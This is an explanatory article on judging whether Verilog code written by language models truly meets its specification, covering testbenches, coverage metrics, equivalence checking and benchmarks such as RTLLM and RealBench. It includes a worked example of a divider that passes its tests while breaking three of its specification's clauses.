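# Judging whether hardware code written by language models meets its specification, beyond passing its tests

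## Background: how hardware is specified, written and tested

Engineers build digital chips from register-transfer level (RTL) code, which they write in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog. The code describes a circuit as a set of registers, which are small memories that each hold a value, and the logic that computes each register's next value. Engineers start from a specification, which consists of the prose, tables, diagrams and interface definitions that state what the circuit must do.

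Large language models now write RTL too. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, found one paper on the subject from 2020 and 66 from the first nine months of 2025. Researchers mostly score the models' designs by running each one against a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a design in simulation and checks its outputs. Engineers want to know whether the design complies, meaning that it satisfies the specification for every input sequence the specification allows. Passing a testbench is evidence of compliance, and the strength of that evidence depends on the testbench.

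### A small circuit

Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting VerilogEval*, use a short example circuit that stores an 8-bit number and outputs that number plus one. With the signals renamed and a line or two removed, it looks like this:

```verilog
module inc_reg (
  input  logic       clk,
  input  logic       rst,
  input  logic [7:0] d,
  output logic [7:0] y
);
  logic [7:0] r;          // the register

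  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) r <= 0;
    else     r <= d;

  assign y = r + 1;
endmodule
```

The clock, `clk`, is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1. Each time it rises, the register `r` becomes zero if the reset signal `rst` is 1, and takes the value of the input `d` otherwise. It keeps that value until the next rising edge. The `assign` line has no memory, so `y` follows `r` immediately. A real design has thousands of registers, and they all update at the same edge, each using the values the others held just before it. This is the main difference from software, where one line runs after another.

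Reset exists because a register holds an unknown value when the power comes on (simulators write it as X). The reset here is synchronous, so it acts only at a clock edge, whereas an asynchronous reset would act at once. It puts zero in the register, which makes the output 1, so somebody who took "resets to zero" to mean the output would build a different circuit. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) had to take particular care over such details when they rewrote teaching exercises as text prompts for *VerilogEval*: which clock edge counts, whether a 1 or a 0 triggers the reset, and whether the reset waits for the clock.

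### Why late errors cost so much

Yang and colleagues divide chip development into seven phases: architectural specification, RTL design, functional verification, logic synthesis, place and route, physical verification, and preparation for fabrication. In logic synthesis, a tool translates RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates, the storage elements and the wires between them. Some legal Verilog, such as an explicit time delay, has no counterpart in gates, so code can simulate well and still be useless as a circuit description.

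Engineers can fix an error found in simulation by editing the code and running the simulation again. If the error turns up after manufacture, the company has to correct the design and pay for new masks, the patterns from which the factory prints each layer of the chip. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, put the mask cost of such a "respin" in the millions of dollars for advanced processes, not counting the delay. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChipBench*, write that design bugs can cost a company billions. Errors also become harder to trace as the work progresses. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026), in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, point out that a misread sentence in the specification shows up in later phases only as a wrong bit.

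### One test, step by step

A testbench has four parts. The stimulus is the sequence of inputs. The design under test receives it. A reference model receives the same inputs and computes what the outputs should be, and a checker compares the two. Here is a test of four clock edges on the circuit above:

| Rising edge | `rst` | `d` | `r` after the edge | `y` | Expected `y` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
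| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At edge 3 the sum wraps round, because 256 does not fit in eight bits. The checker finds no mismatch, so the design passes. Suppose a model instead wrote a circuit that stores `d + 1` and outputs the register directly. Its output would be correct at edges 2 and 3 but would be 0 instead of 1 at edges 1 and 4, so this test would reject it. A checker that ignored the outputs produced by reset would accept it.

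Some checkers ignore Verilog's unknown values because engineers often write reference models in Python or C++, which have no equivalent. Comparing outputs before the registers settle would therefore raise false alarms. The tool that Yu and colleagues built to test such models holds reset for 20 cycles and compares outputs only afterwards.

Liu and colleagues combine hand-made and random inputs, from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for harder ones, and compare outputs at clock edges. They get the expected values by running a reference design, a trusted implementation of the same specification. The testbenches of RTLLM, another widely used benchmark, contain the expected behaviour instead. Both benchmarks use golden testbenches, meaning testbenches whose results are treated as the final verdict on a design.

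### Coverage

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised. Line coverage is the share of code lines that ran. Edges 1 and 2 above are enough to bring it to 100%, since one runs the `if` branch and the other runs the `else` branch. Toggle coverage is the share of signal bits that changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. The four edges toggle every bit of `r` but only two of the eight bits of `y`. Functional coverage counts situations that an engineer listed beforehand, such as "reset arrives while the register holds a non-zero value".

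These numbers can differ widely. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write testbenches, includes a run with 100% line coverage, 50% branch coverage (the share of `if` outcomes taken) and 0.6% toggle coverage, meaning that every line ran but almost no signal changed value. Coverage of any kind measures what the tests reached, whether or not anything checked that the outputs were right. In *AgentDV* (2026), 73% of the tests a Qwen model wrote for one cryptographic block passed, compared with 36% of Claude's, yet Claude's tests exercised more of the design.

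### Formal checking

Simulation only samples a design's behaviour. The incrementer has 256 possible register values, 256 input values and 2 reset values, which makes 131,072 combinations for a single clock edge. A thousand random cycles test fewer than 1% of them. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ input pairs. Formal tools translate the circuit into logic and search for a proof that covers every case.

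Equivalence checking proves that two designs give the same outputs for every input sequence. *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) synthesises the model's design and a reference design into netlists and compares them with a commercial prover. The method needs a trusted reference design, which often doesn't exist for a genuinely new circuit.

Property checking needs no second design. It proves that a design always satisfies a stated rule, or else returns a counterexample, an input sequence that breaks the rule. Engineers write such rules as assertions, statements about signals over time in a form that a tool can check:

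```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) rst |=> y == 1);
```

This assertion requires that whenever `rst` is 1 at a rising edge, `y` is 1 at the next. A simulator can check it while a test runs, but the result then covers only the cycles in that test.

### How models produce RTL

The simplest way to generate hardware code with a language model is to give it the specification in a single call and have it return a module. The alternative is an agent, a model with access to tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) describes a typical loop, in which a program sends the task to the model, runs any tools requested in the reply, sends back the results, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The tools are a compiler, a simulator, a linter (which flags suspicious code) and a synthesis tool. In practice, the model compiles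 and simulates its draft, then uses any errors to repair the code.

Whether the loop helps depends on how people build it. Yubeaton and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems meant for agents. It solved 47.4% with all the files in one prompt and no tools, 42.4% as a basic agent, and 47.6% as an agent with a stricter prompt that made it read every file, plan, edit and verify, in that order. In *RTL-Interact*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that tools raised GPT-5.2's score from 41.5% to 51.5% on 302 single-turn problems. The results may differ because the agents in the first experiment also had to find their way around a file system, and some runs crashed.

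An agent that simulates its code needs a testbench. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the model write one from the specification, but only when a separate scoring model gives the first draft of the code a low score. Across 312 tasks, their system accepted 56.4% of first drafts without writing a testbench, and 96.0% of those passed the official tests. Other systems give the agent the golden testbench, which causes other problems.

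### The benchmarks

Five collections of problems recur in this literature. The code lengths below are averages from Jin and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Contents | Lines of code | What decides a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerilogEval v2 | 156 small problems from the teaching site HDLBits, each posed as code completion and as specification-to-RTL | 16 | Testbench that runs a reference design alongside |
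| RTLLM v2 | 50 designs: arithmetic, control, storage and some larger modules | 46 | Testbench with expected behaviour written in |
| CVDP | 783 problems in 13 categories, including writing, modifying and debugging RTL, and writing testbenches and assertions | – | For code, mostly a simulation harness hidden from the model |
| ChipBench | 44 modules to write, 89 debugging cases, 132 reference models to write | 62 | Testbench that runs a reference design alongside |
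| RealBench | 60 modules and 4 complete systems from open-source encryption, SD-card and processor designs | 241 per module, 3,537 per system | Testbench with 100% line coverage, then equivalence checking |

For *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP), Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025) had about 35 hardware engineers write 1,313 problems and kept 783 after quality checks. Of these, 617 are for a single exchange with a model and 166 are for agents. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of RTL benchmarks, explains that the public release leaves out the reference solutions so that models cannot learn them in training.

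The designs in these benchmarks are small by industrial standards. Yu and colleagues say that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines, while those in the older benchmarks run from 10 to 76. RealBench comes closest to working conditions, with specifications that average 197 lines per module and include diagrams. Jin and colleagues added the equivalence check to RealBench because they had seen designs pass a testbench and then fail a proof.

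### What a pass rate counts

A model's output varies from one call to the next, so researchers sample several designs per problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* designs passes. Liu and colleagues took over the estimator that software benchmarks use:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\left(1 - \frac{C(n-c_i,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}\right)$$

Here *P* is the number of problems, *n* the number of designs sampled for each, and $c_i$ the number of those that pass on problem *i*. $C(a, b)$ is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* designs drawn from the *n* all fail, and the sum divided by *P* averages over problems. If 5 of a model's 20 designs for a single problem pass, its pass@1 is 5/20, or 25%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, about 81%. The higher figure is only useful to someone who can tell which of the five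 designs is good, so pass@1 is the number to look at.

The formula counts a design as passing if the benchmark's official check accepts it, and does not refer to the specification. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) states that for VerilogEval, RTLLM and CVDP, a design is correct when it passes the official testbench.

Rates from 2026 look like this, with *Kolpona* (2026) supplying the figures for an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model:

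| Source | System | VerilogEval | RTLLM v2 | CVDP | ChipBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon, one call | 147 of 152 | 39 of 42 | – | 14 of 16 |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, first draft | 90.3% | 81.3% | – | – |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, test and repair | 93.1% | 86.7% | – | – |
| *Kolpona* | Qwen3.8-27B agent | 94.9% | 92.0% | 59.0% | – |
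| Yubeaton and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | – | – | 58.6% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Opus, one call | – | – | – | 30.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Li and colleagues excluded 26 problems they judged defective and used only the standalone ChipBench modules, so the rise from 30.7% in January to 14 of 16 reflects both better models and an easier, cleaner set. They also suspect that the single-call scores partly reflect memorised solutions. On CVDP, the *Kolpona* figure covers 78 specification-to-RTL problems, while the Gemini figure covers the wider single-turn set and dates from March, before Gemini 4. Still, one call to a current model solves nearly all the small textbook problems, while measured failures remain common on the longer CVDP problems.

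The published RealBench scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to how current models perform. OpenAI's o1-preview got 13.3% of the modules right and none of the four systems. But Jin and colleagues counted a design as right only if it passed the equivalence check, whereas every figure in the table above is based on testbench results.

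## How a design can pass its tests and still break its specification

A pass is a fact about the tests that somebody ran, while compliance is a fact about every input the specification allows. Yang and colleagues write the condition for a pass in one line:

$$\forall t \in T:\ \text{sim}(V,t) = \text{expected}(t)$$

Here *V* is the design and *T* is a finite set of tests. The simulator produces sim(*V*, *t*), and the testbench supplies expected(*t*).

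Compliance takes a few more symbols. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the clauses, meaning the separately checkable requirements in the specification, and let *E* be the set of input sequences that the specification allows. The design complies if

$$\forall x \in E,\ \forall i:\ C_i(x, V(x))$$

where *V*(*x*) is the sequence of outputs the design produces for the inputs *x*. The set *E* is there because most circuits rely on some good behaviour from their surroundings. Li and colleagues write this into their contracts (formal versions of a specification) as a separate environment condition, which the design may assume while it meets its own obligations. If the specification rules out starting a second calculation before the first has finished, a design that goes wrong when somebody does so still complies.

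*T* is finite and *E* usually isn't, since an input sequence can have any length. A test also accepts only one output, even where a clause allows several. So a compliant design is sure to pass only if every test lies inside *E* and each expected value is the only output the clauses allow. A design that passes is sure to comply only if the expected values are right and the tests cover all of *E*. Real testbenches don't meet either set of conditions, so a pass doesn't prove compliance and a failure doesn't prove a violation.

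Industrial teams run into this too. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "scoreboard escape" for a bug that violates a requirement but isn't caught by a full run of the test suite. The scoreboard is the part of an industrial testbench that compares the design's outputs with the reference model's.

### A divider with three faults

Take a circuit that divides one 16-bit unsigned number by another. It hands over its result with a pair of signals, `valid` and `ready`. *System Verilog Implementation*, a tutorial that builds a similar divider, gives the usual rule: the circuit sets `valid` to 1 when it has a result, the receiver sets `ready` to 1 when it can take one, and the data counts as transferred only when both are 1. The specification has five clauses:

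- **C1.** For a non-zero divisor *b*, the quotient *q* and remainder *r* satisfy *a* = *qb* + *r*, with *r* < *b*.
- **C2.** If the divisor is zero, the circuit raises an error flag and returns quotient 0.
- **C3.** The circuit holds the result until the receiver accepts it.
- **C4.** Reset acts only on a rising clock edge.
- **C5.** The result comes within 18 cycles of the start.

It also allows a new division to start only after the receiver has taken the previous result. Suppose a model returns this:

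```verilog
module div16 (
  input  logic        clk, rst, start, ready,
  input  logic [15:0] a, b,        // dividend, divisor
  output logic        valid, error,
  output logic [15:0] q, r         // quotient, remainder
);
  logic [15:0] d;                  // stored divisor
  logic [4:0]  n;                  // steps left
  logic [16:0] t;

  assign t     = {r, q[15]};       // bring down the next bit
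  assign error = 0;

  always @(posedge clk or posedge rst)
    if (rst) begin
      n <= 0;
      valid <= 0;
    end else begin
      valid <= (n == 1);
      if (start) begin
        d <= b;  q <= a;  r <= 0;  n <= 16;
      end else if (n != 0) begin
        q <= {q[14:0], t >= d};
        r <= (t >= d) ? t - d : t;
        n <= n - 1;
      end
    end
endmodule
```

This is long division in binary. The register `q` starts with the dividend. In each cycle the circuit moves the top bit of `q` into the remainder and subtracts the divisor if it fits. It then sets the bottom bit of `q` to 1 if it subtracted and 0 if it didn't. After 16 steps `q` holds the quotient. If the circuit takes `start` at edge 0, the steps happen at edges 1 to 16 and the result is visible to the receiver at edge 17. C1 and C5 therefore hold for all inputs.

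The code violates the other three clauses. The error flag is stuck at 0, and when the divisor is zero, every subtraction succeeds, so the quotient comes out as 65,535. `valid` stays high for exactly one cycle whatever the receiver does, because the code never reads `ready`. The words `or posedge rst` make the reset act immediately instead of waiting for the clock.

The design almost certainly passes its testbench, which draws 1,000 pairs of numbers uniformly at random and keeps `ready` at 1 throughout. The testbench resets the circuit once, before the first division, changing `rst` in step with the clock. Whenever `valid` and `ready` are both 1, the checker compares the quotient, the remainder and the error flag with the expected values. It also counts the cycles.

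Only a zero divisor could make it fail, and one divisor in 65,536 is zero. The chance of drawing at least one in 1,000 pairs is

$$1-(1-2^{-16})^{1000} \approx 1.5\%$$

For a 95% chance of hitting the case, the testbench would need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 2⁻¹⁶) pairs, or about 196,000, which would take about 3.5 million clock cycles. A single hand-written test is enough to hit it. Rerunning the 1,000 pairs doesn't help if the random generator starts from the same seed, because it draws the same pairs.

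Even a test that draws a zero divisor may miss the bug. In Verilog, dividing by zero gives the unknown value X, so a reference model that only computes `a / b` supplies no expected quotient, and a checker that skips unknown values will accept an output of 65,535. In Python, the same division stops the program with an error, so a hurried test writer may avoid it by drawing divisors from 1 upwards.

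C3 is a different matter, because no number of pairs can expose that fault. Here are the values at the edges where the result is due, first with the receiver as tested and then with one that needs two more cycles:

| | Edge 17 | Edge 18 | Edge 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `ready`, as tested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `valid`, compliant design | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `valid`, this design | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `ready`, slow receiver | 0 | 0 | 1 |
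| `valid`, compliant design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `valid`, this design | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an always-ready receiver, a compliant divider also lowers `valid` after one cycle, so the two circuits look identical. With the slow receiver, `valid` and `ready` are never both 1, and the result is lost.

The test misses C4 in the same way. Synchronous and asynchronous resets have both cleared the registers by the time the checker starts comparing, so the test treats them alike. To distinguish them, a test would have to raise and lower `rst` between two rising clock edges while a division is running. A compliant circuit ignores that pulse, but this one stops the division and never produces a result.

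### Why full line coverage gave no warning

One reset and one division run every line of `div16`, so its line coverage is 100%. Line coverage can't detect the missing zero-divisor behaviour because there is no code for it. A compliant divider would have an extra branch for a zero divisor, and in 98.5% of runs none of the 1,000 pairs would exercise that branch. The compliant design would then score lower than the incomplete one.

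Toggle coverage does better here. `error` and `ready` never change value during the test, and a toggle report lists both, which suggests that C2 and C3 need attention. It gives no hint about C4, because `rst` rises and falls during the test. Functional coverage would show the gap if an engineer had listed "divisor is zero" as a case to cover, but an engineer who thinks of that case can just as easily write the test for it. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues point out that functional coverage neither measures nor checks behaviour that nobody modelled. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single coverage metric can establish that verification is complete.

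Three short tests, one with a zero divisor, one with a slow receiver and one with a reset pulse between clock edges, would expose all three faults in under a hundred cycles, but the hard part is knowing that the design needs these tests.

### What lets a violation through

A design can pass its tests and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Uniformly random inputs, for example, test a divider very unevenly. The chance that the quotient is at least *k* is about 1/(2*k*). Half of all random pairs give a quotient of 0, and only about two in a thousand give 256 or more, so the upper half of the quotient's bits goes almost untested.

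A divider that MIT publishes for teaching shows a similar gap. It works by repeated subtraction. In each cycle, the code first checks whether what remains of the dividend is zero, and if so, it returns quotient 0 and gives the divisor as the remainder. That is wrong whenever the division comes out even. For example, 46 divided by 23 gives quotient 0, remainder 23. Because this check comes before the one for a zero divisor, 0 divided by 0 raises no error. MIT's testbench tries 1976/23 and 1976/0, and the circuit gets both right, though the testbench has no automatic checker, so a person has to look at the waveforms. Roughly one uniformly random pair in 5,400 divides evenly, so a thousand such pairs would have a 17% chance of finding the fault.

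Line coverage would have helped with this divider. The faulty branch is there in the code, and neither of the two tests runs it.

**Unchecked outputs.** Suppose somebody adds the test 0/5 to run the unexecuted branch. The branch returns the correct quotient, 0, but a remainder of 5 instead of 0. A checker that looks only at the quotient accepts this result, even though coverage is complete. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark of RTL projects, uses the standard terms for these two problems. Low reachability means that the tests don't reach part of the design, and low observability means that they reach it but an error there never shows at a point that somebody checks. The testbenches in its projects have a median coverage of about 67% and a median of one assertion each, and they pass 95–97% of the generated code that compiles.

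Mature testbenches have the same weakness. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues examined four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, along with the testbenches its developers use:

| Block | What the scoreboard compares | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulse-width modulator | Pulses whose period matches the prediction | Pulses with any other period, phase delay, 0% and 100% duty cycles |
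| Pattern generator | The data bits | Timing of the clock divider, idle output levels |
| SPI controller | Bytes sent and received | Chip-select timing |
| Random number generator | Generated bits, command status | Alert outputs |

The first row is the most worrying. If a bug changes the period of a pulse, the scoreboard silently discards that pulse, so it never makes the comparison that should show a mismatch.

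The same researchers planted faults in these blocks and had a language model compare the recorded signals with the documentation. One of the faults it missed kept the random number generator from ever raising its fatal alert. The researchers remark that missing behaviour is harder to spot in a recording than a wrong value. C2's error flag is also missing, but its checker does compare the flag and only lacks the input that should raise it.

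The model also reported nine anomalies in the unmodified blocks, which had no planted faults and passed their tests. The researchers confirmed each as a genuine contradiction between the documentation and the RTL. For example, according to the documentation, disabling a channel of the pattern generator "is equivalent to an FSM reset", where an FSM is a finite-state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of named states. In the RTL, however, a channel disabled halfway through a pattern stays active. The documentation may be out of date, but the passing tests can't settle that, because they never compared the design with the documentation.

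**The simulated surroundings can be too easy.** The tests missed C3 because the simulated receiver behaved better than the specification requires of real receivers. Adding more tests of the same sort cannot fix this, and sometimes the testbench cannot produce the difficult case at all. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues had formal proofs that 41 of their planted faults made the design break a documented rule, each with an input sequence that exposed the violation. They tried to replay each sequence with the testbench's own input routines and failed in five cases, mostly because the routines could not generate the inputs.

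If one engineer misreads a clause and then writes both the circuit and the test's expected values, the two agree and the test passes. The same happens when one language model writes both. For example, if the model takes C3 to mean "present the result for one cycle", its testbench might include a slow receiver and still expect `valid` to drop after one cycle.

Having a second model write the expected values gives only limited protection. RTLLM includes a pulse detector whose output should go high in the same cycle as the final 0 of the pulse. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each working directly from the prompt, both got that timing wrong. If one had written the design and the other the expected values, the two might well have agreed. Li and colleagues list this problem among those with an ambiguous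 prompt, so researchers disagree about whether the models misread it.

Errors also enter when a model turns the specification into an executable reference. In *AutoVeriFix*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025) have one model write a Python version of the circuit, then use it to test Verilog written by another. They chose Python because models had seen much more of it than of Verilog, and it did work better. Of the Python references GPT-4 wrote for RTLLM v2, 94% were functionally correct, but the reference was still wrong for three designs in fifty. These language models are old by now, but an error in the reference has the same effect whichever model makes it.

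An ordinary RTL simulation can count cycles, as C5 requires, but it treats logic as instantaneous, so it can't show whether a calculation will fit between two clock edges on a physical chip. Replacing the sixteen steps of `div16` with the single line `q <= a / b` would easily meet C5. Lecture slides from MIT (2025) show such a one-cycle divider built for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. After layout, the slowest path through the logic missed its deadline by 21.4 nanoseconds. For comparison, one cycle of a 100 MHz clock lasts 10 nanoseconds.

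Other defects arise when a synthesis tool turns the code into gates. If combinational code (logic without memory) leaves out a case, the tool adds a latch to hold the old value, which gives the circuit unintended memory. Combinational signals that depend on one another in a loop can make the circuit electrically unstable. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* checks for both problems before generating any Verilog, because a design can pass every simulation vector and still contain them. In its experiments, Sonnet 4.6 working directly from the prompts passed the tests on 32 RTLLM designs, but two of those failed to synthesise.

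### Compliant designs that fail

A testbench that is stricter than the specification can cause the opposite error, rejecting a design that complies. C2 specifies the quotient and the error flag when the divisor is zero, but not the remainder. If the reference design returns remainder 0 and another design returns the dividend, both comply, but a checker that compares every output rejects the second. C5 sets a limit of 18 cycles, so a divider that computes two bits per cycle and finishes in half the time also complies. A testbench that reads the outputs at edge 17 can reject this divider because the result may no longer be there.

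Under the definition Li and colleagues use, one description refines another if it permits only behaviours that the other also permits. A compliant design and the reference design both refine the specification, but they need not match each other. A difference from the reference is therefore a reason to check the specification's clauses, but is not by itself a violation.

Benchmarks contain many cruder cases. In RTLLM, the testbench for the divider `radix2_div` requires a handshake signal, `res_ready`, that the specification never mentions. The specification for `freq_divbyeven` gives the module a different name from the one in the testbench, which also assumes a division factor of six that the specification never states. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* attributes both failures to the benchmark. The `radix2_div` design passed a separate testbench whose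 inputs a model had generated from the specification alone, which supports that attribution.

Expected values can also be wrong. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which concerns the related language VHDL, describes a testbench with a constant that should have had its top 20 bits set but had the wrong bits set. The testbench went through several versions before the constant was corrected, and until then a correct design would fail.

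Researchers can disagree about what caused a failure. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* attributes its failures on VerilogEval problems 149 and 153 to the model, because every new attempt produced nearly the same mismatches, which suggested that the model was consistently misreading the prompt. Li and colleagues audited the same benchmark and found that problem 149's testbench contradicts its prompt and that problem 153's prompt is ambiguous. If they are right, a model that fails the same way every time may just be following the prompt.

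They classify a total of nine problems in VerilogEval and ChipBench as contradictory, because the prompt specifies one behaviour and the testbench checks for another. Any design that passes one of these testbenches therefore violates its specification.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Suppose a model writes 100 designs, of which 60 meet the specification and 40 violate it. All 60 compliant designs pass the testbench, and so do 12 of the other 40.

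| | Complies | Violates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes** | 60 (correct pass) | 12 (false pass) | 72 |
| **Fails** | 0 (false fail) | 28 (correct fail) | 28 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 12 false passes can be expressed as two different rates. Of the 72 designs that pass, 12 (17%) violate the specification, and this is the relevant rate for an engineer whose design has just passed. Someone evaluating the testbench needs to know how often it passes designs that violate the specification, which is 12 times out of 40 (30%).

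The 17% depends on the model as well as on the testbench. Let *p* be the share of designs that comply and *m* the share of violating designs that pass. If every compliant design passes, the share of passing designs that violate is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

With the same testbench and *m* fixed at 30%, the share of passes that are false depends on how many of the model's designs comply. If 90% comply, about 3% of the passes are false. If only 20% comply, 55% are false.

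Tan and colleagues report a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of passing designs that are wrong, like the 17% figure. In ordinary statistical usage, the term means the share of violating designs that pass, like the 30% figure. Their rate fell from 28.4% to 7.60% on RTLLM v2 with GPT-4 when they told the model which parts of its Python reference the tests had missed and had it write more tests. They attribute the drop to better tests, which is probably right in part. But their system also uses those tests to repair the Verilog, so the feedback may have raised *p* as well as lowering *m*, and the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. They also found that every design their tests rejected was wrong, which corresponds to the zero in the "Fails" row of the table.

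Papers also label missed faults differently. When a faulty design passes, Tan and colleagues call it a false positive, because "positive" means that the design passed. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of RTL, calls it a false negative when a reviewer accepts faulty code, because "positive" there means that the reviewer reported a bug.

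## How often designs that pass turn out to be wrong

Measuring how often passing designs are wrong requires a second check that is stricter than the testbench. Most researchers have used an equivalence check against a reference design, and some have used another testbench or extra tests. These checks are sometimes wrong too. Excluding the smallest samples, the reported share of passing designs that are wrong ranges from under 1% to over 70%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and second check.

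### GPT-4-Turbo on RTLLM

Jin and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's designs for the RTLLM v2 problems with the benchmark's testbenches and with a formal comparison against the reference designs. Of the designs that passed the testbenches, 44.2% failed the formal comparison. This figure covers one model from 2023 on 50 small problems, so it is misleading to quote it as a fact about model-written RTL in general.

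A better model would lower the share of passing designs that are wrong, even with the same testbenches. GPT-4-Turbo's pass@1 on RTLLM v2 was 51.3% in the same paper. If both numbers come from the same designs, about 29% of the model's designs were equivalent to the reference, and 32% of the rest passed the testbenches. If a current model wrote equivalent designs 80% of the time and 32% of the others still passed, about 7% of its passes would be false. Nobody has measured this, and the 32% might not hold, since a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

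The sample is also smaller than it looks, because for their main results Jin and colleagues drew 20 designs per problem at a low temperature, which keeps a model's outputs similar. That would make 1,000 designs for RTLLM, with about 513 passes and 227 failed proofs among them. A dozen problems could produce all 227 failed proofs, so a few vague specifications or weak testbenches can change the figure substantially.

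RTLLM has weak testbenches. *GateTruth* planted small faults in 46 of the benchmark's reference designs, and 33 of the testbenches missed more than 5% of the faults, including three that missed all of them. Real errors must therefore account for some of the 44.2%, but probably not all of it.

### What a failed equivalence check can mean

Take a small arithmetic unit with a two-bit operation code:

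| `op` | Specification | Reference design | Generated design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | a + b | a + b | a + b |
| 01 | a − b | a − b | a − b |
| 10 | a AND b | a AND b | a AND b |
| 11 | (nothing) | 0 | a |

The specification doesn't define the output for `op` = 11, so a test writer who works from it leaves that code out, and the generated design passes. The equivalence checker then returns a counterexample, `op` = 11 and `a` = 1, where the design and the reference differ. The reference outputs 0 there, but that value is an arbitrary choice, like the divider's remainder after a division by zero, so the design still complies with the specification.

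Start-up values cause the same problem. If the specification requires a reset before use, a design can leave its registers' initial values undefined and still comply. But if the reference design happens to initialize its registers to zero, the two circuits can differ in the cycles before the reset. An engineer can tell the tool to ignore those cycles, or to assume that code 11 never occurs, but someone has to know that the specification permits this.

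Other counterexamples expose plain mistakes. For *RTL-BenchLS*, a benchmark of about 10,000 designs, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted blocks of code and had models restore them. One block computed the overflow flag of an 8-bit unit that can add and subtract. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the textbook formula for signed addition, which gives the wrong flag when the unit subtracts.

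An equivalence check can also pass a wrong design, because a design that matches the reference copies any violation the reference contains. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues had a language model write assertions from the documentation of the OpenTitan blocks. Of the 167 assertions that reached a formal tool, 86 failed on the unmodified reference RTL, and most of those 86 correctly stated a documented requirement that the RTL doesn't implement. For example, according to the random number generator's documentation, a request for random bits is acknowledged after the requester has consumed them all, but the RTL sends the acknowledgement as soon as the bits exist. A design that followed the documentation would fail an equivalence check against this block.

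Let *f* be the share of passing designs that fail the equivalence check, *v* the share of those that really violate the specification, and *g* the share of equivalent designs that violate it because the reference does. The quantity an engineer wants is

$$f\,v + (1-f)\,g$$

With *f* = 44.2%, *v* = 75% and *g* = 0, an estimated 33% of passing designs are wrong. Raising *g* to 5% increases the estimate to 36%. Jin and colleagues report only *f*. RTLLM's specifications average about 21 lines and leave many details unspecified, so 44.2% is more likely to overestimate the violation rate than to underestimate it.

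### The RealBench modules

Jin and colleagues wrote the RealBench specifications so that another engineer could build each module from the text alone, and several writers reviewed them. They also worked on the text and the testbenches together, and added each function that the tests covered to the specification. A failed equivalence check on these modules is therefore better evidence of a violation than one on RTLLM, although equivalence checks still overstate violations wherever the text leaves something open.

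The last two columns here follow from the paper's pass@1 figures for the 60 modules:

| Model | Compiled | Passed tests | Equivalent | Passes that were not equivalent | Compiling, non-equivalent designs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 27.0% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9% | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% | 14% |
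| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% | 4% |
| o1-preview | 28.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

The testbenches, which had full line coverage, rejected 78% of GPT-4-Turbo's non-equivalent designs that compiled. But more than half of its designs that passed were also non-equivalent, because it wrote so few equivalent ones.

None of o1-preview's passing designs failed the proof, but this is weak evidence that its passes are reliable. The researchers sampled the model only once per module because of its cost, so its 13.3% pass rate represents just eight designs. If 30% of its passing designs were wrong in the long run, a sample of eight would still contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. All the passing designs from CodeV, a small model trained for Verilog, failed the proof, but it produced only three or four of them in 1,200 attempts.

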